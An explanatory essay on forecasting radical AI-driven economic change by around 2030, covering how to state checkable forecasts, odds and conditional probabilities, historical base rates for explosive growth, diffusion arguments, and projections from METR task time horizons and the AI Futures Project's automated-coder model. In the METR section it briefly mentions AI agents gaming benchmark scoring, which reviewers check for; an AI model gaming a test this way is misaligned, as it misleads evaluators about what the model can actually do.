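# Forecasting radical AI-driven change by around 2030: the arguments, the bets and how to judge the odds

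## Stating the forecast so that it can be checked

Forecasts of radical AI-driven change are estimates of whether, and how soon, artificial intelligence (AI) will alter the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. Economists, AI researchers, company heads and people with good records in forecasting tournaments have published very different estimates. Some expect machines to be able to do most office work before 2030 and output to surge soon after. Others expect the American economy to keep growing at about 2% a year, with AI as one more useful technology.

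This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. The forecasters are often predicting different events, and until they predict the same one, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is about facts.

### What the terms refer to

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the idea in 2016 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, points out that his definition concerns an outcome, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a kind of technology. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but almost every forecaster has their own definition.

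A capability milestone is a specific thing that AI systems can do, even if few people use them for it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use across firms and households. Explosive growth is economic growth several times faster than any sustained rate on record, and the usual thresholds are 15% or 30% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 15% doubles in five and one growing at 30% in under three. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, describes a wager that applies the 30% threshold to world output, with a deadline in 2043.

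These events can happen years apart, or some can happen without the others. A laboratory could have a system that does an accountant's whole job while most accountants work as before, and all accountants could be using it while national output grows at 3%.

One proposed threshold for transformative AI is that it performs 80% of human tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks. The percentage therefore means little unless the forecaster also specifies which year's tasks count.

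### Odds, and a bet on the wrong event

Odds of *a* to *b* against an event correspond to a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*), so odds of 4:1 against mean a probability of 1/5, or 20%. Someone who stakes $1 on the event to win $4 gains on average if its probability is above 20% and loses on average if it is below, which makes 20% the bet's implied probability. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll agreed on these odds in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The 20% lies between their own probabilities and need not be what either man believes.

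The blogger Scott Alexander published a fuller set of numbers in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A commenter replied that in that case employment in knowledge fields should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered to bet on it at 3:1.

Alexander had forecast what AI would be *able* to do, but the reader wanted to bet on how employers would already have responded to it. The reader's arithmetic was correct, since 25% is 3:1 against.

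Alexander gave separate odds for the "diffusion gap", which he defined as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gave a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He started from the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and a capable enough system could do much of the work of installing itself. Regulation could slow adoption, and it accounts for nearly all the probability he put on gaps longer than ten years.

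Another commenter multiplied the two numbers. A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 times a 25% chance of a gap under three years gives 1/16, or about 6%, for AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030. This is closer to a floor than to an estimate, since AGI in 2028 with a two-year gap would count too. The calculation also assumes that a short gap is as likely after an early AGI as after a late one. Still, 1/16 is 15:1 against, so by that calculation the reader's 3:1 was far from the right odds. The reader's bet also required more to happen, because employment might not collapse even if AI did half of the work.

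### Splitting the forecast in two

The commenter's multiplication is a piece of a more general identity, which holds for any capability milestone and any later transformation:

P(transformation) = P(capability) × P(transformation given capability) + P(no capability) × P(transformation without it)

Splitting the forecast this way requires no theory of AI, but both events first need a definition and a date. The split exposes disagreements that a single number hides. In an invented example, Anna gives the capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and transformation a 10% chance of following by 2033 if it does. Ben gives the capability 10% and transformation, if the capability arrives, 60%. Both give transformation a 0.5% chance if the capability doesn't arrive. Anna's total is 6.2% and Ben's is 6.5%, so they seem to agree. But if the capability arrives in 2030, Anna's forecast of transformation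 rises to 10% and Ben's to 60%.

Forecasters disagree both about whether AGI will arrive and about how much growth it would cause. The economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) gave a 14% chance to a very rapid AI scenario for 2030, but the median economist expected growth of only about 3.5% a year even if it came true. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide spread of growth estimates largely to AI researchers expecting AGI and economists mostly not expecting it. That is surely part of the explanation. But the surveyed economists still did not forecast explosive growth when told to assume something close to AGI, so a large part of the dispute must be about how much growth such AI would cause.

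The last term of the identity is usually small, though its size depends on how strictly the forecaster defines the capability. If "capability" means beating professionals in *every* office occupation, AI that fails in three obscure ones has not reached it but could still transform the economy. A stricter definition lowers P(capability) and raises the chance of transformation without it. A forecaster who lowers the first number without raising the second will underestimate the total probability of transformation.

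### Forecasts with an "if" in them

P(transformation given capability) is a conditional forecast, which means it assumes some other event has happened. Many published forecasts are also conditional, though sometimes the condition appears only in a footnote. Alexander says in a note that he assumes no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, announced in August 2026 that its dates would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then its members had not settled whether to assume this, and some had been assuming the opposite of what their supplementary materials implied.

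An "if" can move a date by years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel put AGI at 2050, on a demanding definition. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100 at all, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying through, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the date at which it reaches 50% falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This treats the panel's medians as if they belonged to one person, which is good enough for a rough conversion.)

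### The most likely year and the median year

The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The modal year is the single year in which the event is most likely to happen. For a technology that might come soon but might also take decades, the modal year is usually earlier than the median year.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 12% chance of happening in 2027, 11% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the rest of the century. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster is 88% confident that the event will not happen that year. The median is 2031.

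The difference between a most likely year and a median caused a good deal of trouble for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The year in the title was the authors' most likely year at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline had been close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

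Several newspapers later reported that the group had pushed back its prediction. They had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with output from a new model run on Lifland's median settings, not Kokotajlo's. The forecasts had in fact moved later by then. Kokotajlo's median had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller change than counting from 2027 would give.

Alexander described his "modal scenario" as AGI in 2031, but gave a median of 2034. If his 25% chance of AGI "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he put 25 percentage points on the eighteen months after he wrote and another 25 on the seven years from 2028 to 2034. For 2031 to be the single most likely year, more than half of that second 25 would have to fall in it. He probably meant 2031 as a representative story, which is reasonable, rather than as the peak of a distribution.

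### Five forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Event | By | Probability | Assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027; 2034; 2045 | 25%; 50%; 75% | No nuclear war or similar catastrophe, no international pause |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code | January 2030; January 2035 | 60%; 80% | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
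| Median panel expert, Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 | 50% | It happens before 2100 |
| Average economist, Forecasting Research Institute | The world most resembles a scenario in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business like a competent chief executive | 2030 | 14% | Nothing further |
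| Break-even point, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | US real output per person at least 15% above its peak of a year or more before | End of 2033 | 20% | Nothing further |

The first four rows are about capability and the last is about growth. Halstead's 60% and the economists' 14% both refer to about 2030, but one person could accept both forecasts without contradiction, because a company could reach the coding milestone while its systems were still very bad at running a business.

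Rows one and three are closer in subject, and some of the differences in their wording can be adjusted for. For 2039, a straight line between Alexander's figures for 2034 and 2045 gives about 61%. The panel's median expert gave 25% if AGI comes this century, or about 20% overall. Alexander's figure assumes no pause, but in the same essay he gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed one before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. If we generously assume that every such pause would come before AGI and delay it past 2039, his 61% falls to about 37%. The conditions could therefore explain up to 24 points of the 41-point gap. The other 17 are some mixture of the panel's stricter definition and a real difference of opinion, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two.

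The wording of a question can also shift a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to economic deployment. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so much of the 69-year gap seems to come from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

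The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would later judge that a rapid scenario had come true, then reported the answer, 23%, as though it were the scenario's probability. A forecaster who is certain that a quarter of the panel will wrongly say yes would answer 25% to the question the institute asked, but would put the scenario's probability at zero. The comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

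Forecasters who agree on the wording can still disagree substantially. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and share a definition of AGI, but in January 2026 their medians were still four years apart. The two sides of the growth bet spent two days agreeing on what would count as 15% growth, and still took opposite sides at 20%.

### A checklist

Some forecasts never get as far as a disagreement. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* closes its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how anybody will score it. Outsiders can sometimes repair this kind of thing. The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a version precise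 enough to turn out false, then gave it about a 6% chance. It is better if the forecaster does the work. Alexander's forecast is clearer than most, and even so it passes only some of these tests:

1. Event. Is it something AI can do, something people use it for, or a change in the economy? Alexander is clear that he means the first, and his reader still missed it.
2. Threshold. He gives 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but not the year whose jobs count, how good the work must be, or what it may cost.
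3. Data source. Alexander names none. The growth bet relies on a quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the expert panel on its own majority opinion, which is vaguer but at least somebody can count it.
4. Deadline. This should be a day. "By 2027" could mean the first of January or the last of December, and a quarter of Alexander's probability depends on which.
5. Conditions assumed. If the forecast leaves out wars, pauses or new laws, it should say so and preferably say how likely they are, because without that figure nobody can turn the forecast into a plain probability.

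## Taking starting odds from economic history

Before considering AI, a forecaster can ask how often the economy has grown as fast as the forecast requires. That frequency is a base rate, which the forecaster then adjusts up or down using evidence about AI. The growth bet described above pays out if US output per person rises 15% above an earlier peak by the end of 2033. Base rates for that outcome range from about 0.1% to 24%, depending on which part of history the forecaster uses.

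### The record

American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) puts growth in output per person in the most advanced economies at about 2% a year since 1900. World output has grown faster, at about 3% a year, because population has also risen and poorer countries have been catching up.

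Years of very fast growth are rare, and most have an explanation that has little to do with new technology. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already had. The fastest years of modern American growth came in the Second World War. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures, real output grew by about 18% in 1941, 19% in 1942 and 17% in 1943. The population grew by a little over 1% a year, so output per person still rose by more than 15% in all three years, though only just in 1943. (Davidson's summary of the case against explosive growth includes the incorrect claim that no country has ever grown faster than 10%.) The United States entered those years with millions of people out of work and factories idle after the Depression, and the government bought nearly everything they could make. Since 1947, when the quarterly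 series behind the growth bet begins, the fastest calendar year has been 1950, at 8.7%.

Over millennia, though, growth has sped up. In the series Roodman assembled, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An economy doubles in about 2,300 years at the first rate, 230 years at the second and 23 years at the third. The Industrial Revolution took place during the last tenfold increase. Most of the figures before 1500 are close to guesswork, because economists infer output from population estimates.

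### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what to expect of an event that has not yet happened, for somebody who knows nothing else about it. Suppose every year carries the same unknown chance *p*, and that at the outset every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without the event, low values of *p* have become more credible. Averaging over what remains gives the chance that the next *m* years also pass without it:

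P(none in the next *m* years) = ∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one such year is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). None of the 80 years from 1947 to 2026 qualifies, and seven more remain before the bet's deadline, so the chance is 7/88, or about 8%.

If *s* of the *n* years did qualify, the chance that none of the next *m* years will is the product of (*n* − *s* + 1 + *k*)/(*n* + 2 + *k*) for *k* from 0 to *m* − 1. We can use this formula to calculate how the war changes the answer.

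| Record | Years | Qualifying | Chance of at least one by end of 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–2026 | 80 | 0 | 8% |
| 1821–2026, leaving out 1941–43 | 203 | 0 | 3% |
| 1821–2026, including the war | 206 | 3 | 13% |
| 1930–2026, including the war | 97 | 3 | 24% |
| 1930–2026, war counted as one event | 95 | 1 | 13% |

(Annual figures for the nineteenth century are rough, and the table takes it that no year before 1930 reached 15%.)

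The 24% is hard to defend. The rule treats years as separate draws, but 1941, 1942 and 1943 were part of one mobilisation, so it is more sensible to count them as one event. They show that measured output can rise that fast in a large industrial economy, but they are poor evidence of how often a new technology makes it happen, so a forecaster interested in AI should probably leave them out.

That still leaves a choice between 3% and 8%. No year qualifies in either record, so the difference comes almost entirely from when each record starts. Both estimates also depend on Laplace's assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of the event in the first year. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and lowers the 8% to about 4%.

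Another weakness is that the rule ignores the size of the event. No year since 1947 has had growth of 15%, 30% or 300%, so the rule assigns 8% to each, which is obviously too high for the higher thresholds.

Forecasters who model the size of growth have the opposite problem. Davidson describes statistical projections in which growth to 2100 averages about 2% a year, give or take one point, and explosive growth would lie more than 25 standard deviations from the central estimate. But those models assume that growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run rate, which is what the two sides disagree about. The result should not persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

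### Which past cases are comparable

The case for using the last two centuries is that the data are decent and the economy was similar to today's. Railways, electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, while American output per person kept growing at close to 2% a year. If AI is comparable to these technologies, the past two centuries are the right comparison.

People who expect radical change group AI with a much shorter list of changes that includes the rise of farming and industry. On that view, the years since 1820 are a poor guide to AI's effects, just as a farmer's records from 1500 to 1700 would have been a poor guide to the nineteenth century.

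*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), formally models two million years of output as three stretches of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Each growth rate is more than a hundred times the one before. If the next jump is similar, output will double about every two weeks. Hanson thought such a jump likely within a century, provided faster growth is possible at all.

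His estimates of the date are much less precise. They depend on what he assumes stays constant from one stretch to the next, and include 1976, 1996, 2032, 2067 and 2120. He tested his method by fitting it to data that stopped in 1900. A simpler version, which adds up four growth curves, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold growth, because it had full industrial growth arriving about forty years too late.

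A quarter of a century later, Hanson's model can also be tested against actual growth. In his preferred version, industry's contribution overtakes farming's in 2020, when the fitted growth rate is midway between the farming and industry rates, at about 5.5% a year. Davidson puts actual world growth over the two decades before his 2021 report at about 3.5% a year. So the model was already overestimating growth substantially before any new jump was due.

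Hanson's table can also supply a base rate, but the result depends on how time is measured. Two jumps in 10,000 years gives a chance of about 0.14% in any seven-year period. But calendar time may be the wrong measure, because a bigger economy makes more discoveries in a year. Hanson instead counts doublings of output, with roughly nine under hunting, eight under farming and at least nine so far under industry. That is two jumps in about 26 doublings. At 3.5% growth, seven years is about a third of a doubling, so the chance is a little under 3%. This is only the chance that a jump begins, and the last one took more than a century to raise world growth from 0.3% to 3%.

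Roodman drops the separate stretches and fits one curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. In his equation the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. He adds random shocks, which turn that date into a spread of dates with a median of 2047. Davidson reports that the fitted model gives about a 10% chance that world growth passes 30% a year by 2033.

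Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast that output will become infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive and population growth slowing.

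Population growth slowed because richer people began having fewer children, and Davidson thinks this also explains why economic growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke in the leading economies around 1880. Models like Roodman's leave out the break, so by Davidson's estimate they imply that world growth should already be about 7%. When he starts the curve from actual recent growth instead, explosive growth arrives about 40 years later, which leaves very little chance of it by 2033.

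The evidence for the older acceleration is shaky. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, with a single slow step up afterwards. He still thinks the loop was real, partly because of a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions cut off from each other for about 10,000 years. By 1500 the regions ranked in technology exactly as they had ranked in population when they were first cut off. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. However, Eurasia, the most populous region, also had better plants and animals to domesticate.

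If Davidson is right about the loop, AI that can replace workers would restore it, because more output could again buy more labour. The distant past would then be a good precedent once such AI exists, so it is evidence about P(transformation given capability) but a poor source for the starting odds. Davidson's own estimates take AI into account. He puts the probability of world growth above 30% a year by 2100 at "more than 10%" in his conclusion and about 30% in an appendix. He is sceptical that it will happen in the first two decades.

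Other research suggests that a steady 2% may be too high. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. He found that it rises by roughly equal amounts each year, rather than by equal percentages as the usual theory holds. The yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that professional forecasts fit this pattern too. If they are right, percentage growth drifts down between steps, and a forecaster's default should be a slowdown. Three steps in under four centuries also means that growth regimes change more often than Hanson's list suggests, but none of those steps took growth close to 15%.

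A starting chance of about 3% for the bet's event seems reasonable. Two centuries without the war and Hanson's count in doublings both give that figure, though their agreement is partly coincidence. Starting at 1% or 8% would not be a mistake, but an estimate of 30% would have to rest mostly on evidence about AI.

### The argument from slow diffusion

Even technologies that change the economy usually take decades to do so. Electric motors reached factories in the 1880s, but the large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and people who knew how to run it.

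Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", now known as the Solow paradox. American firms had spent heavily on computers since the 1970s, but output per hour did not begin to accelerate until around 1996, and the full gains took several more years (Bove, 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*). Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco suggested in May 2026 that AI may be at the same early stage.

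This precedent supports forecasts of explosive growth less than it seems to, because US output grew by less than 5% in every year of the computer boom when it finally came.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of the argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and its sequels. They expect large effects, since by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says those effects will unfold "over decades".

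Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better models speed up the early stages but do little for the last one, where the obstacles include regulation, liability and the difficulty of coordinating many parties. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the harm the delay does. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, so the steps still holding up the work tend to be ones AI can't speed up.

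So news about capabilities should hardly change their forecast. They were puzzled when readers adopted their view after a disappointing model release, because they had never predicted that progress would stall. They accept that the whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

The four stages are hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological. But the stages alone don't establish how long each one lasts. The estimate of decades comes from the historical cases, which all involve tools that people had to learn to use. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, for example. Scott Alexander suggests that capable AI could instead do much of its own installation, and the history of motors and computers cannot settle whether he is right.

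Electrification and computing both took place within the two centuries that produced the 3%, so that figure already reflects how slowly they spread. A forecaster who starts at 3% and then cuts it to 1% because "technologies diffuse slowly" is counting the same evidence twice. Adoption lags belong in the conditional forecast, as evidence about how soon transformation would follow after AI became capable enough.

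### How fast AI is spreading

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is spreading far faster than motors or computers did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They answer that the popular chart of this growth compares ChatGPT with services that were invitation-only at first or useless until friends had joined, and that two months of curiosity is no evidence that habits changed. They also pointed out that the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later. That point is weaker now, because OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

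Revenue is better evidence than the number of users, because people rarely keep paying for something they tried only once. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth on the previous quarter had slowed to about 47%, which would still be nearly fivefold over a year. But four quarters of revenue at that level would equal only about 0.2% of American economic output, and some of the customers are abroad. Hanson cautions in his paper that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, and that nearly all of them slow down as the economy's size limits them. Very occasionally one keeps growing fast, and the whole economy speeds up to match it.

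Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare a US Census Bureau survey, in which about 17% of firms used AI in March 2026, with one by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 88% did in November 2025. The Census Bureau samples all American firms, which are mostly small, while McKinsey's respondents are mainly large corporations that chose to answer. Both figures can be roughly right for the firms they cover. By December the Census figure had reached about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

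Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from the end of 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. The share of workers using AI is therefore growing by a few points a year. Their reliance on it may be growing faster, because a daily user in late 2026 can give AI a task that would have taken a person all day or ask a chatbot one question, and both count the same in the poll.

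Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this in a passage quoted in the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They concede that AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% within three. They object that the comparison ignores how much people used each one, and that computers cost much more. However, AI's lower price is one of the reasons to expect it to spread faster than computers did.

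The same passage converts those hours into a rise in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive. At that rate, raising output per person by 15% in one year would require 60% of all work hours to switch to AI in that year. No adoption figure from 2026 is close to that pace. A larger gain per hour would lower the requirement, and AI that did whole jobs unaided would remove it, because output would no longer depend on how many hours people worked.

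## Projecting AI capabilities from trends

A forecaster who starts at about 3% has to decide how far the evidence about AI should raise that figure. Most people who expect radical change by around 2030 use the same basic method. They find a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily, estimate how long it takes to double, and extend the trend to a level they think would matter. If the measure is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to reach a threshold *T* is:

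months = *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings from *H* to *T*. Growing 32-fold takes five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months.

### How METR times a task

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and is used as a measure of difficulty. The AI usually finishes several times faster.

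METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

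P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a *k* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

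A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have since grown a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to distinguish strong models. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of 16 hours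 or more, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

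The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the trend's slope stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change it, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

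### A worked projection

Suppose the leading model had a 3-hour horizon at 80% success at the end of April 2026, 20 months before the end of 2027. The table also gives the date when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about one working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2027 | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 141 hours | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | 96 hours | Mid-2029 |
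| 7 months | 22 hours | Late 2031 |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting value. If the true horizon in April was about 1.3 hours instead of 3, the four-month projection reaches one working year about five months later. A doubling time of seven months instead of four delays it by more than two years. Even a tenfold higher threshold adds only 13 months at the four-month pace.

### From horizons to automated coding

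The AI Futures Project built a model that uses horizons to predict when AI will reach the milestone in Halstead's forecast above. The project calls this milestone an Automated Coder, meaning AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

The AI Futures Model uses "effective compute", the amount of computing used to train a system, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires, and projects when the leading company will have it. Progress can accelerate before then because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next system.

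In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added results from three new models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Only Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

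The simple formula shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Starting from 3 hours, it takes 60 months to reach a horizon of three working years at the old pace, and 38 months to reach one working year at the new pace. About 9 of the 22 months saved come from the lower threshold and the rest from faster doubling. So a good part of the shift rested on his impression of one model. But Lifland moved his forecast about as far without lowering the threshold, which suggests the faster trend was enough to justify the shift.

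By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less happy with time horizons as the only basis for the forecast, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more ways of estimating the effective compute required. One extrapolates revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

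An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with a doubling time of 5 months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For that, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The evidence for those inputs is poor. A METR study of developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. The forecasters argue that the growth is still real if employees always exaggerate by about the same amount. That is reasonable, but coding agents became very popular during those seven months, and growing enthusiasm may have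 led employees to exaggerate more. Even so, starting from METR's lowest figure of 1.04 and keeping the other inputs the same moves the forecast back by only two years, to spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found "somewhat encouraging". I would be less encouraged, because the methods overlap. Better coding agents raise horizons, uplift and revenue together, and the same three people chose the parameters.

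| August 2026 forecast of an Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

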